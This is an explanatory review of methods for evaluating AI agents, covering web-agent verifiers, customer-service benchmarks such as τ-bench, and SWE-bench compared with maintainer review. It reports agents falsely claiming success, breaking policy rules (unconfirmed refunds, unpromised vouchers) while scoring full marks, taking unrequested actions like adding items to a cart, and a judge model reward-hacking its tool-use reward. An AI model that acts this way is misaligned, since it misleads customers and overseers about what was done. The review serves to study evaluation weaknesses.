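The verifier checks for side effects in a separate step, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong. One agent was asked only to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor, but it also put the sensor in the shopping cart. Across three benchmarks and two agents, the verifier recorded at most two side effects per 100 attempts, compared with between 40 and 108 hallucinations.

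The outcome verdict depends on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Rosset and colleagues assume that users care about their main purpose and would forgive small things, such as $5.95 rounded to $6 or a table booked through a different site than the one they named, but not an unrequested warranty. Because the models' answers vary, the verifier can run the final scoring steps several times and take the median process score and the majority verdict on the outcome. It then assigns each failure to a step and a category.

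### Separate scores for process and outcome

The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} \text{earned points}_i}{\sum_{i \in A} \text{maximum points}_i},$$

where $A$ is the set of criteria that apply. Suppose the three face wash criteria carry 4, 3 and 3 points. The agent identifies the right product but misspells the brand (3 of 4) and finds it on Amazon (3 of 3). Amazon then demands a login that the user never supplied, and the agent reports this clearly. The verifier gives full marks on the last criterion, since the agent could do nothing about the login, so the process score is 9/10 = 0.9. The outcome is a failure because the user has no face wash on the way. If the agent had instead given up after one misplaced click, it would have earned nothing on the last criterion, and its process score would have been 0.6.

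The verifier treats CAPTCHAs, sold-out products and closed businesses the same way as the login wall. It deducts points when the agent chooses the wrong product, invents facts or ignores an available filter. If the agent meets an obstacle but delivers a correct result by another route, the outcome counts as a success.

A company that wants to know how many customers got what they asked for needs the outcome score. The process score is more useful to a developer who wants to improve the agent, because penalizing an agent for a login wall teaches it nothing about shopping. But an agent trained on the process score alone could earn full marks by describing obstacles well, and might learn to find more of them.

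On WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, an agent running on GPT-5 succeeded in 63.5% of attempts when judged by process (with a pass mark of 0.8) and 39.9% when judged by outcome. Obstacles beyond the agent's control may not explain the whole gap, because an attempt that loses only a point or two for a wrong final answer can still reach 0.8.

### Error rates against older judges

To test the verifier, Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench, a collection of attempts by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent, each labelled by people for both process and outcome. In-house experts labelled 140 attempts on WebTailBench. Annotators hired through Browserbase labelled another 106 on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark on live websites, with at least two people per attempt.

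The two older judges are WebJudge, from the previous section, and the judge from the WebVoyager benchmark. The WebVoyager judge reads the agent's final answer and all the screenshots, or the last 30 if there are too many, but not the full list of actions. The table compares the outcome verdicts with the human labels.

| Evaluator and model | False pass / false fail (140) | Kappa (140) | False pass / false fail (106) | Kappa (106) |
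|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% / 24% | 0.31 | 60% / 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% / 44% | 0.43 | 28% / 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% / 33% | 0.44 | 40% / 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% / 57% | 0.33 | 26% / 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% / 32% | 0.64 | 8% / 31% | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier almost never passed a failed attempt, but it rejected nearly a third of the successful ones. With GPT-5.2, the older judges gave fewer false passes but more false fails, and WebJudge's overall agreement with people fell on the 140 attempts.

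The Universal Verifier's advantage seems to come from both its design and the model it runs on, although Rosset and colleagues credit the design rather than the model. In another of their experiments, they ran the verifier on GPT-4o. Its kappa on the 140 attempts was 0.53, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge on the same model, so the design helps. But its false-pass rate was 36%, and that rate reached zero only with GPT-5.2. A developer who used the design with a cheaper model would therefore not get the low false-pass rate. The verifier's overall agreement with people was slightly higher with GPT-5 and o3, an earlier reasoning model, than with GPT-5.2, but it also produced a few more false passes.

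The verifier's strictness also changes how agents compare. On WebVoyager's own tasks, the benchmark's judge passed 90.6% of the GPT-5 agent's attempts and 74.6% of Fara-7B's. The Universal Verifier passed 71.0% and 37.9%, widening the GPT-5 agent's lead from 16 percentage points to 33. Nobody labelled these attempts by hand, so these figures don't establish which evaluator is right.

### Agreement with human annotators

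The paper's most ambitious claim is that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. The 140 attempts can't establish this, because the developers also used them to improve the verifier. The set is also small. The published rates imply that 59 of the attempts failed, and a verifier that wrongly passed none of them could still wrongly pass about 5% of failures in general.

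The 106 attempts are a better test because outside annotators labeled them in two stages. The annotators first judged each attempt without seeing the verifier's scores, then saw its verdict and reasoning and said whether they agreed. The error rates in the table above use the labels from after the second stage.

| | Before seeing the verdict | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa, verifier and annotators | 0.39 | 0.63 |
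| Kappa, annotator and annotator | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| False-fail rate | 62% | 35% |
| False-pass rate | 5% | 4% |

(The values of 0.63 and 35% differ slightly from the 0.58 and 31% above, which are averages over three runs.) Before the annotators saw the verdicts, the verifier agreed with them clearly less often than they agreed with each other. The comparison also favors the verifier, because a majority label should be less noisy than one person's opinion and so easier to agree with. Even in the first stage, the annotators worked from the verifier's rubric, which may have drawn their attention to the same things.

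The published rates imply that the annotators counted 29 successes at first and 17 afterwards, and that the verifier had passed 15 attempts, 11 of which were successes on either count. Agreement therefore rose because annotators withdrew successes that the verifier had rejected. Of the 34 individual judgments that changed, 31 went from success to failure, in line with the verifier.

Some of these changes were clearly corrections. One annotator had passed an agent that was looking for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911, because it had set all the right filters. The verifier identified a cheaper car in the filtered results. In another case, the agent had found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. Anyone can check such facts against the screenshots. But a detailed argument can also persuade people when it is wrong, and this experiment doesn't separate correction from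 persuasion. Showing annotators equally detailed arguments for incorrect verdicts would measure how easily such arguments persuade them.

Another reason for caution is that agreement measured on one agent's attempts, with one group of annotators, may not carry over to others. WebVoyager tested its judge on 300 tasks and found a kappa of 0.70 with people, the same as between people. On the two sets here, the judge's kappas were 0.31 and 0.13, although it ran on a newer model.

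Annotators agreed less about process than about outcome. Their kappa was 0.45 when they gave a simple verdict on the process and 0.36 when the researchers derived the verdict from rubric scores. The verifier's kappa was 0.43. Judging whether an agent's steps were reasonable is harder than judging whether the user got what she wanted, so the standard for a process score is less certain.

Even outcome labels depend on who sets the standard. Rosset and colleagues had an expert review 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench's annotators had marked as successes, all from agents that finished within their step limit. The expert counted 8 as failures. In one, the agent was asked to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot. With only 30 cases reviewed, the true share of such successes that the expert would reject could be from about an eighth to almost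 half. If the stricter readings are right, the judges in the previous section had lower precision than published.

### Letting an AI agent design the verifier

Rosset spent three weeks and 32 experiments on the verifier, which has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. The team then tested whether an AI agent could do the same work. They gave Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, the general design principles and the verifier's code with all the prompts deleted. The agent could run the verifier on the 140 attempts and rewrite the prompts to raise kappa, and the system undid any change that increased false passes. A second agent checked that the first didn't copy the test cases into the prompts.

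In about a day, the agent reached a kappa of about 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for Rosset. It mostly adjusted thresholds and wording in response to individual errors. Rosset had drawn general rules from such errors, and these rules produced the largest gains. For example, when the verifier marked attempts as failures over trivial points, such as an unsupported remark that most Coursera courses are free to audit, he added a rule to separate nitpicks from critical failures.

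When the agent started from Rosset's finished version, it improved on his best result. Its most useful change was to show the rubric score to the model that decides the outcome. If the score was at least 95%, the model had to name a specific critical problem before it could fail the attempt. But the size of the improvement is uncertain, because kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 across runs with identical prompts. The agent rejected one set of changes in its eighth run and accepted the same set in its tenth. The agent also tuned and tested on the same attempts.

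*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon's cloud division, points to the same conclusion. In the study, coding assistants wrote complete evaluations for 20 agents. At baseline, only 17.5% of the evaluations ran and gave meaningful results at the first attempt. The assistants measured too many things, more than 12 per agent, and often planned a sensible rubric but wrote code that only counted keywords. With instructions and templates that captured experts' methods, the rate rose to 65%. This rate measures whether an evaluation works, which is a lower standard than agreeing with human verdicts.

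### Judges that look for evidence

The Universal Verifier examines the record thoroughly, but it cannot check anything outside it. If an agent looking for the cheapest car never opened the page that lists it, the car will not appear in any screenshot. An evaluator with a browser could search for that page.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) reviews evaluators that carry out checks before they decide. An ordinary judge computes a verdict $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$ from the attempt $x$ and the context $C$ that the developer supplies. An agentic judge works in a loop. In state $s_t$, which holds its findings so far, it chooses a check $a_t$, receives a result $o_t$, and updates its findings to $s_{t+1}$. When it stops, it bases the verdict on the final state. A check might open a file, query a database, run code or search for a source. The survey's definition also covers fixed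 sequences of targeted checks on existing material, so it includes the Universal Verifier.

A judge that does more doesn't necessarily reach better verdicts. You et al. compared five agentic judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. But those benchmarks mostly test whether a judge shares people's preferences between answers, so they may undervalue a judge that is good at finding missing facts.

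Training seems to matter as much as access to tools. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to compare two long answers after searching Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature. It chose the better answer 91% of the time, while a similar model trained on the same 27,000 pairs without search reached 68%. Giving GPT-4o the tools without this training raised its accuracy from 54% to 63%. However, each pair came from a language model answering a question once with a source document and once without, which favours a judge that can search for such sources. On two outside benchmarks, the search-trained model averaged 78.5%, barely above the 78.1% of a model that used no tools but had about 15 times as much training data.

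When Hu and colleagues trained the judge by rewarding only correct verdicts, it avoided searching and guessed. They then added a reward for good tool use, even when the verdict was wrong, and the judge searched far too much. This is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward without doing what it was meant to measure. They fixed it by rewarding tool use only when the final verdict was correct.

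These checks take time and money. For a typical attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the Universal Verifier makes 65 model calls, not counting repeated runs for majority voting, while a basic judge makes one. Many of the calls can run at once, and a cheaper model can rate the screenshots, but a company with 1,000 attempts a day would still pay for 65,000 calls. On a live system, an evaluator that takes actions must also use only read-only checks, or it may cause side effects.

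### When experts disagree

These methods work best when a page or database contains the answer. Some work has no such source, and experienced people disagree about its quality. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied this disagreement using proposals for AI safety research. Researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. Their preferences agreed an estimated 53% of the time before discussion. After discussion, the estimate was 68% for preferences they held with strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the text.

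For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences with a gap of at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. The test leaves out the pairs on which experts were unsure, so the results apply to the easier cases.

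Both the researchers and Fable 5 might do better with more effort. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one commenter estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 had reasoned only briefly in text and could not search the web. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, even though both are at the frontier on general agent benchmarks. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

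## Customer-service agents: checking results and instructions without the database

It is easier to agree on whether a refund was correct than on whether a research proposal is good, because the company has a written policy and a database that records every payment. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for customer-service agents that uses both. It simulates an online shop and an airline, each with a database, a policy document, and tools for reading and changing records. A language model plays the customer, following instructions hidden from the agent.

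### Scoring a conversation by its final database

In one task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The task's author has worked out the correct result in advance: the agent should return the bottle, change nothing else, and tell her the figures 54.04 and 41.64. When the conversation ends, a program computes

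$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required figures. Otherwise each is 0. The agent can take any route to this result.

The method needs every task to have exactly one correct result. If the instructions did not specify how Davis wants to receive her money, the simulated customer might choose a different card in each run, and the database would differ even though the agent had made no mistake. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each shop task more than 40 times, looked at the tasks where the agent rarely succeeded, and rewrote ambiguous instructions. The successor, τ²-bench, added a telecom domain. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that the customer in this domain can also use tools, as happens in technical support.

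A live company has no such answer key and can't issue test refunds to find one. Having an employee work out the right result for every conversation would duplicate the agent's work.

### What a correct database can hide

Suppose the lamp shop's policy has four rules. Agents must verify a customer's identity before opening her order, wait for her agreement before sending money, tell her that refunds take five days, and never promise compensation. The agent opens the order before asking for her postcode. It announces a $40 refund and sends it without waiting for a reply. It tells her the money will arrive tonight, and when she complains about the trouble, it promises her a $10 voucher.

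The conversation earns full reward because the ledger shows 40 dollars on the right card and the messages contain "40". The agent broke all four rules, but none of the violations changed a record. The voucher may be the most expensive violation, because the customer will come back to claim it.

Yao and colleagues acknowledged that an agent could earn a full score even if it issued a return without the customer's confirmation. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) checked 1,368 attempts at τ²-bench's shop tasks for violations of two rules. In 17 attempts, the agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of these earned full reward. In three others, the agent changed an address when the policy no longer allowed it, and all three earned full reward.

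Agents rarely broke those two rules, but broader checks find many more violations. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports that between 27% and 78% of the successes recorded on τ-bench hide a violation. The method relies partly on language-model judges, so some of the reported violations may be judging errors.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) avoids that problem by checking the rules in code. It simulates 47 real cases in which an advocate helps a patient obtain care from insurers, clinics and suppliers. Whenever the agent acts, a program checks that the agent has permission, that it has evidence for the facts it uses, and that no rule prohibits the action. Of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke at least one rule, and in 164 of those the agent lacked a necessary permission.

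Counting violations also removed the difference between two of the agents. Claude Opus 5 reached all the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%, but each did so without breaking a rule in 52.5%.

### Near-misses and agents that do nothing

The database comparison can also be wrong about the result itself. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the official checking programs of several benchmarks with near-misses, which they made by removing a step from a correct solution or slightly changing a value. They also tested the programs with attempts in which the agent did nothing.

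| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (airline and banking) | 146 | 33 accepted a near-miss; on 24 others, doing nothing passed the database comparison |
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 accepted a wrong attempt or rejected a correct one |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 gave full marks to a correct code change with one block removed |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 40 accepted numbers 6% off, although the limit was 5% |
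| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 accepted a defective output; none accepted doing nothing |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 39 | 3 accepted a defective output; none accepted doing nothing |
| SWE-bench Verified | 140 | 138 consistently rejected empty and damaged code changes |

On the 33 τ²-bench tasks that accepted a near-miss, the program caught an average of 53% of the near-misses. The other 24 are airline tasks in which a correct agent changes no records, for example because the policy forbids what the customer wants. On 23 of these, the program doesn't require any particular information in the messages either, so an agent that never replied would get full marks on them and score about 16% across the 146 tasks. An agent that told the customer her refund was on its way, without sending one, would also pass those 23.

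Zhang and colleagues constructed the wrong attempts, so the figures measure what the programs would accept. Real agents may make these mistakes more or less often.

### Turning a policy into checks

Before a rule can be checked, someone has to state when it applies, what it requires, and what evidence would show whether the agent followed it. A program can then check some rules on its own, but others need a judge for at least part of the decision. The lamp shop's rules would divide as follows.

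| Rule | What a program can check | What a judge must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Verify identity before opening an order | Which tool call came first | Nothing |
| Wait for agreement before sending money | Whether the customer wrote anything between the offer and the payment | Whether her message meant yes |
| Say that refunds take five days | Whether the agent named a different number | Whether "before the weekend" is accurate |
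| Never promise compensation | Whether the system contains a voucher | Whether the agent's words amount to a promise |

The program needs only the log of messages and tool calls, not an expected final database, so a company can run these checks on every live conversation. The log must come from the software, not the agent. In *R2A-Sales* (2026), a benchmark for sales agents, only the evaluation software can write to the record of events, and an agent's claim to have sent a document is accepted only with a receipt from the tool.

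Judges need precise instructions. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, has its judge flag any irreversible action that the agent took without a clear sign that the customer wanted it. It also warns the judge not to require disclosures that the policy does not require.

A true statement can still break a rule, so checking for truth isn't enough. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose tool shows the bonus a person receives for referring a friend. If the agent tells the friend that amount, the records support the statement, but the rules forbid disclosing it. The paper therefore adds a second judge that checks answers against a rulebook.

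Some benchmarks don't grade behavior that requires judgment to assess. BABA-Bench's cases contain 134 conduct rules that are not part of the grade, so its 28% figure probably understates how often agents misbehaved. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, compares databases but adds a yes-or-no question about the agent's final response in 30 cases where the records were not enough to check everything.

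A total count of violations means little unless the rules are of similar importance. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) applied twenty rules to 456 telecom conversations from τ²-bench. The agent identified the customer before changing an account in all 302 conversations where that rule applied. But it broke a formatting rule in 452 of the 456, so nearly every conversation contained a violation. It also skipped a required check of the phone's status bar in 92 of 113 cases. That count is harder to interpret, because deciding when the rule applied required information about the fault that the agent did not have.

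Developers can test their checks on conversations that ended well, but they risk discarding valid checks. *Think Before You Act* (2026) turns a service policy partly into code and partly into questions for a model. It drops any troubleshooting step that the checker reports as missing in more than 5% of correct hand-offs to a human. With only 36 such hand-offs, two reports are enough to drop a step. This removes badly written checks, but it also removes a valid one if agents often skip a required step and still reach the right result.

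A model can also write the checking program for each task. Zhang and colleagues gave a coding agent a library of domain rules and a short guide to writing fair checks. The library helped in a task where a customer wanted to use her free baggage allowance. A program written without it set the allowance to zero and rejected a correct booking, while one written with it counted the free bag her membership entitled her to.

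On 58 τ²-bench tasks, the resulting programs agreed with the official verdicts at a kappa of 0.79. Kappa fell to 0.47 without the library. It fell to 0.25 without the guide, because the programs then contained more checks and rejected more correct attempts. The best ordinary coding tool reached 0.73, but two of its runs can differ by 0.08, so the advantage over it is uncertain. The coding agent also reads the task author's statement of what the task is meant to test, which a live request lacks.

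Programs that check an agent's work need the database as well as the conversation. In one banking task, Zhang and colleagues removed the agent's call that recorded an identity check but left the conversation unchanged. One program accepted the attempt because the customer had given her date of birth. The program written with their method checked the database for the missing record and rejected the attempt.

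### Reconstructing the database from the conversation

Sometimes no database exists yet, for instance when a company wants to test an agent before building the software behind a new service. Realistic simulators take a lot of work to build; the older benchmark AppWorld needed about 100,000 lines of code. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from PayPal, replaces the database with language models, a method it calls Proxy State-Based Evaluation.

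Each test begins with a written scenario that states the customer's goal, the facts she knows, the initial records, the expected final records and the agent's expected behaviour. For the lamp, the scenario would include an order for two lamps at 40 dollars each, a final ledger with one refund of 40 dollars, and a requirement that the agent show the amount first. One model plays the customer and others play the tools.

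After every tool call, another model, called the state tracker, reads the whole conversation so far and writes down what the database would now contain. It changes a record only if the tool reported success, so a refund that timed out doesn't change the ledger. At the end, a judge compares the reconstructed records and the conversation with the scenario. It decides whether the agent reached the goal and, if not, whether the agent or the simulated customer was at fault. Because the scenario also describes how the agent should behave, the judge can catch a refund that the agent sent without showing the customer the amount.

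Chuang and colleagues report that the judges agree with people more than 90% of the time. In the detailed results for 50 conversations, two experts and the judge all agreed on whether the agent had reached the goal in 82.7% of cases. They agreed in 94.7% of cases on whether the simulated tools had invented facts, and in the same share on whether the simulated customer had. The three figures average 90.7%, but the reward depends on the judgment of whether the agent reached the goal, which had the lowest agreement.

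Agreement among three raters is a stricter measure than agreement between two, so the judge must agree with an individual expert somewhat more often. That pairwise rate still cannot average more than about 91%, because the judge disagrees with at least one expert whenever the three raters are split. In a separate check, the state tracker was right after 46 of 50 tool calls.

Success rates depended on which model served as judge. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-5 as judge, with the same models still playing the customer and the tools, the success rates of five agents fell by 5 to 12 percentage points, but their ranking stayed the same. The method therefore seems better suited to comparing agents than to estimating how often one succeeds.

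It also depends on a complete scenario. When Chuang and colleagues deleted some of the scenario's facts, the simulated tools and customers made up more facts. In a live shop, a state tracker could still work out from the real tools' results how much money had gone to the customer's card, but there would be no answer key.

### Fitting a rubric to known outcomes

Without an answer key, a judge has to recognize failure from the conversation, which is difficult when the agent says that all went well. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied these false claims of success on τ²-bench. Agents claimed success in nearly half of their failed airline and retail conversations, but in only 3% of failed telecom conversations. Language-model judges systematically failed to detect the false claims, and a small classifier trained to detect them did better.

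Quinn and colleagues tried to improve the judge's rubric using past cases with known outcomes. Their method, RubricForge, starts with a generic rubric and has a model rewrite it to describe visible signs of success and failure, based on the cases the judge got wrong and their true outcomes. The researchers keep the version that best matches the outcomes of a separate set of cases. With the final rubric for τ-bench, the judge checks whether the agent verified the customer, checked the order, fulfilled the request with the customer's explicit confirmation, used its tools without errors and communicated clearly.

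They tested it on 62 other attempts, using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the judge. The last column of the table adds a judge that marks every attempt as failed.

| | Generic rubric | Fitted rubric | Fail everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| False passes, out of 52 failures | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| False fails, out of 10 successes | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Correct verdicts, out of 62 | 45 | 48 | 52 |
| Kappa | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0 |

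The false-pass rate fell from 0.173 to 0.115. Quinn and colleagues describe this as roughly half, but the number of false passes fell by a third, from 9 to 6. The difference comes entirely from three airline conversations. In one of them, the agent told the customer how much she would save by downgrading her flights but never made the change. Overall agreement did not improve significantly. If the two rubrics were equally good, a difference of this size would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

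Neither version would be safe to rely on with this judge, because six of the eight attempts that the fitted rubric passed had actually failed. A stronger model might do better, but the labels come from τ-bench's database comparison, which limits what any judge can learn from them. An agent that sent the refund without the customer's agreement would count as a success, so nothing in the labels would lead the fitted rubric to penalize it.

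### When a false fail costs more

Quinn and colleagues defend their rubric on the grounds that false passes do more harm than false fails. In their test the two rubrics made the same number of false fails, so the one with fewer false passes is better whatever each error costs. When a judge reduces one kind of error by making more of the other, the costs matter. If a share $p$ of conversations succeed, the expected cost of errors per conversation is

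$$(1-p)\,f_{\text{pass}}\,C_{\text{pass}} + p\,f_{\text{fail}}\,C_{\text{fail}},$$

where $f_{\text{pass}}$ and $f_{\text{fail}}$ are the false-pass and false-fail rates, and $C_{\text{pass}}$ and $C_{\text{fail}}$ are the costs of one such error.

Suppose 900 of a shop's 1,000 conversations succeed, and the fitted rubric makes errors at the same rates as in the test. It would pass about 12 of the 100 failures and reject 720 of the 900 successes. The false passes would cost more in total than the false fails only if each one cost over 60 times as much. If an employee paid 30 dollars an hour needs three minutes to clear a rejected case, each false fail costs 1.50 dollars. A false pass would have to cost more than 90 dollars, which is more than the price of both lamps.

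So the argument holds when failures are common, as in the test, or when a single failure does great harm, such as sending a patient's records to the wrong clinic. The reverse holds when most conversations succeed and a person has to review each rejection, or when a delay hurts the customer, such as when she is waiting for the company to unblock her bank card. False fails can also harm training. If the judge keeps rejecting correct refusals, the agent may learn to grant refunds that the policy forbids.

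### Rubrics written by experts or for one task

People who know the work can also write the criteria themselves. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 1,559 criteria for 75 requests with many instructions, mostly writing and planning tasks. The paper comes from Surge AI, which sells such data and so has an interest in the result.

Their procedure for testing a criterion would suit a service policy. The expert grades an answer by hand and checks that the judge gives the same verdict. She then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's does too. One criterion ruled out alliteration in a poem, and the judge marked "his heart" as a violation, so the expert rewrote the criterion to include a definition. For the lamp shop, she could change the customer's "yes, go ahead" to "let me think about it" and see whether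 the judge's verdict changes.

Such care matters more as the list grows. If an answer must satisfy 20 criteria and the judge wrongly rejects each satisfied criterion 1% of the time, the judge will fail about 18% of perfect answers, assuming its errors are independent.

Mehta and colleagues also trained an agent in a simulated company, using expert rubrics as the reward, and its score on τ²-bench then rose by 7.4 percentage points. Because τ²-bench grades agents mainly by checking databases, the gain is unlikely to come from the agent learning what the rubric's judge favors. The gain does not show how much the experts contributed, because rubrics written by a model might have worked as well.

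Ding (2026), in *ADARUBRIC*, had a model write a separate rubric for each type of task. On web tasks, the correlation with human ratings was 0.51 for a generic rubric, 0.65 for one written for the domain and 0.72 for one written for the task. Further changes to the scoring raised it to 0.79. Ding did not test customer service, but experts there could write criteria for the company's policy once, and a model could add criteria specific to each request, such as showing this customer the amount first. Someone would still have to check the additions for requirements that the customer never mentioned.

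## Coding agents: passing tests compared with maintainers' approval

Software is easier to check than a conversation with a customer, because an evaluator can run the code. SWE-bench Verified, the best-known benchmark of this kind, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task begins with an issue, usually a user's report of a bug, that the project's developers have since resolved. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code).

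### How tests score a patch

Developers who fix a bug usually add tests for it, and the benchmark uses those tests to grade patches. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task has two sets of tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. The second set contains regression tests, which pass both before and after the fix and check whether a patch has broken something else. A patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both sets.

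*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) discusses a typical task. In Django, a framework for building websites, a form field for choosing dates crashed when someone submitted a very large year. The new test, which the agent never sees, submits such a date and checks what the code returns.

Passing tests is among the strongest heuristics available for any agent. The verdict depends on what the code does, not on what the agent says about it. The expected results come from people who know the project, and the regression tests catch some side effects, which most of the web benchmarks' rules would miss. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and kept 500. In Zhang and colleagues' check, the tests rejected empty and damaged patches on almost every task.

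However, the tests exist only because somebody has already solved the problem. For a new request, a person has to read the patch and decide whether to accept it. In open-source projects, this is the maintainers' job.

### The maintainers' review

METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, compared the test results with maintainers' decisions (METR, 2026). It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (which generates documentation) and one from pytest (a testing tool). Their projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by agents running on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged (accepted into their main code) years earlier.

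METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch, though they may have recognized an old fix or the style of AI-written code. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, as they would in their normal work. They could not run the projects' automatic checks on the old code, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. In the main analysis, any patch that failed the benchmark's tests counts as rejected.

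### Adjusting for noise in human judgement

The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches, although their own projects had accepted all of them. They rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of these rejections were probably about details. Such disagreement is common. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118.

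METR therefore divides the agents' approval rates by 0.68. This treats the maintainers as an evaluator with a false-fail rate of 32% and no false passes. METR's reported gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 57.6% of tasks and won approval on 22.7%, a difference of 34.9 percentage points. Dividing 22.7% by 0.68 gives 33.4%, still 24.2 points below the test pass rate.

Out of 100 attempts, the maintainers would reject about 35 patches that pass the tests. If they rejected passing patches at the same rate as human-written ones, they would reject about 18. So the rejection rate for human code accounts for roughly half of the rejections, and the other half need a different explanation.

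The correction is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human patches. The true approval rate for human patches could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 15 and 29 points. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap there may reflect that reviewer's strictness rather than the project's standards.

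### Why maintainers rejected patches

Some patches did not solve the issue or had bugs, and some broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Patches that had bugs or broke other code are false passes in the ordinary sense, because tests are supposed to detect those faults, but the tests were not designed to measure style.

The maintainers' mix of reasons for rejecting patches differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its passing patches that failed at their main purpose. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

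METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise a patch after review. Better prompting might also have fixed many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, so the gap may be different today.

Test scores also rose faster than approval rates, by 9.6 points a year with a standard error of 5.5. If that continued, tests would increasingly overstate agents' usefulness as the agents improved. But the estimate comes from five models. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, approval rates rose faster than test scores.

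### Tests that reject valid patches

METR's main analysis assumes that a patch which fails the tests is never good enough to merge. To check this assumption, the maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches on 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue.

OpenAI's audit, published in February 2026, found far more faults. It covered 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a working patch that uses another name fails immediately. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour the description did not mention, as in a task whose description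 reports one bug but whose tests check fixes for three.

The two results are compatible. OpenAI chose tasks that were likely to be faulty, and the 82 faulty ones it found make up 16% of the whole benchmark. That is already above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated before the audit. METR's sample was only 27 issues and was not random, so the true share could be almost a fifth. METR also set a higher bar by requiring a patch to be good enough to merge, so a patch that worked but was badly written would not have counted as wrongly rejected.

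Aggarwal and Hu used two language-model judges to look for overly strict tests, and the judges flagged 23% of the benchmark's tasks. The Django date task is one of their examples. Its test requires the code to return exactly the string "0-0-0", which does not appear in the issue, so a patch that stops the crash and returns the submitted date fails.

They then had a model loosen the flagged tests and reran 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% passed. Counting all the patches that passed as successes would raise the scores of 30 leading agents by about 7 to 12 percentage points. This is an upper bound, because a looser test also accepts some wrong patches. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

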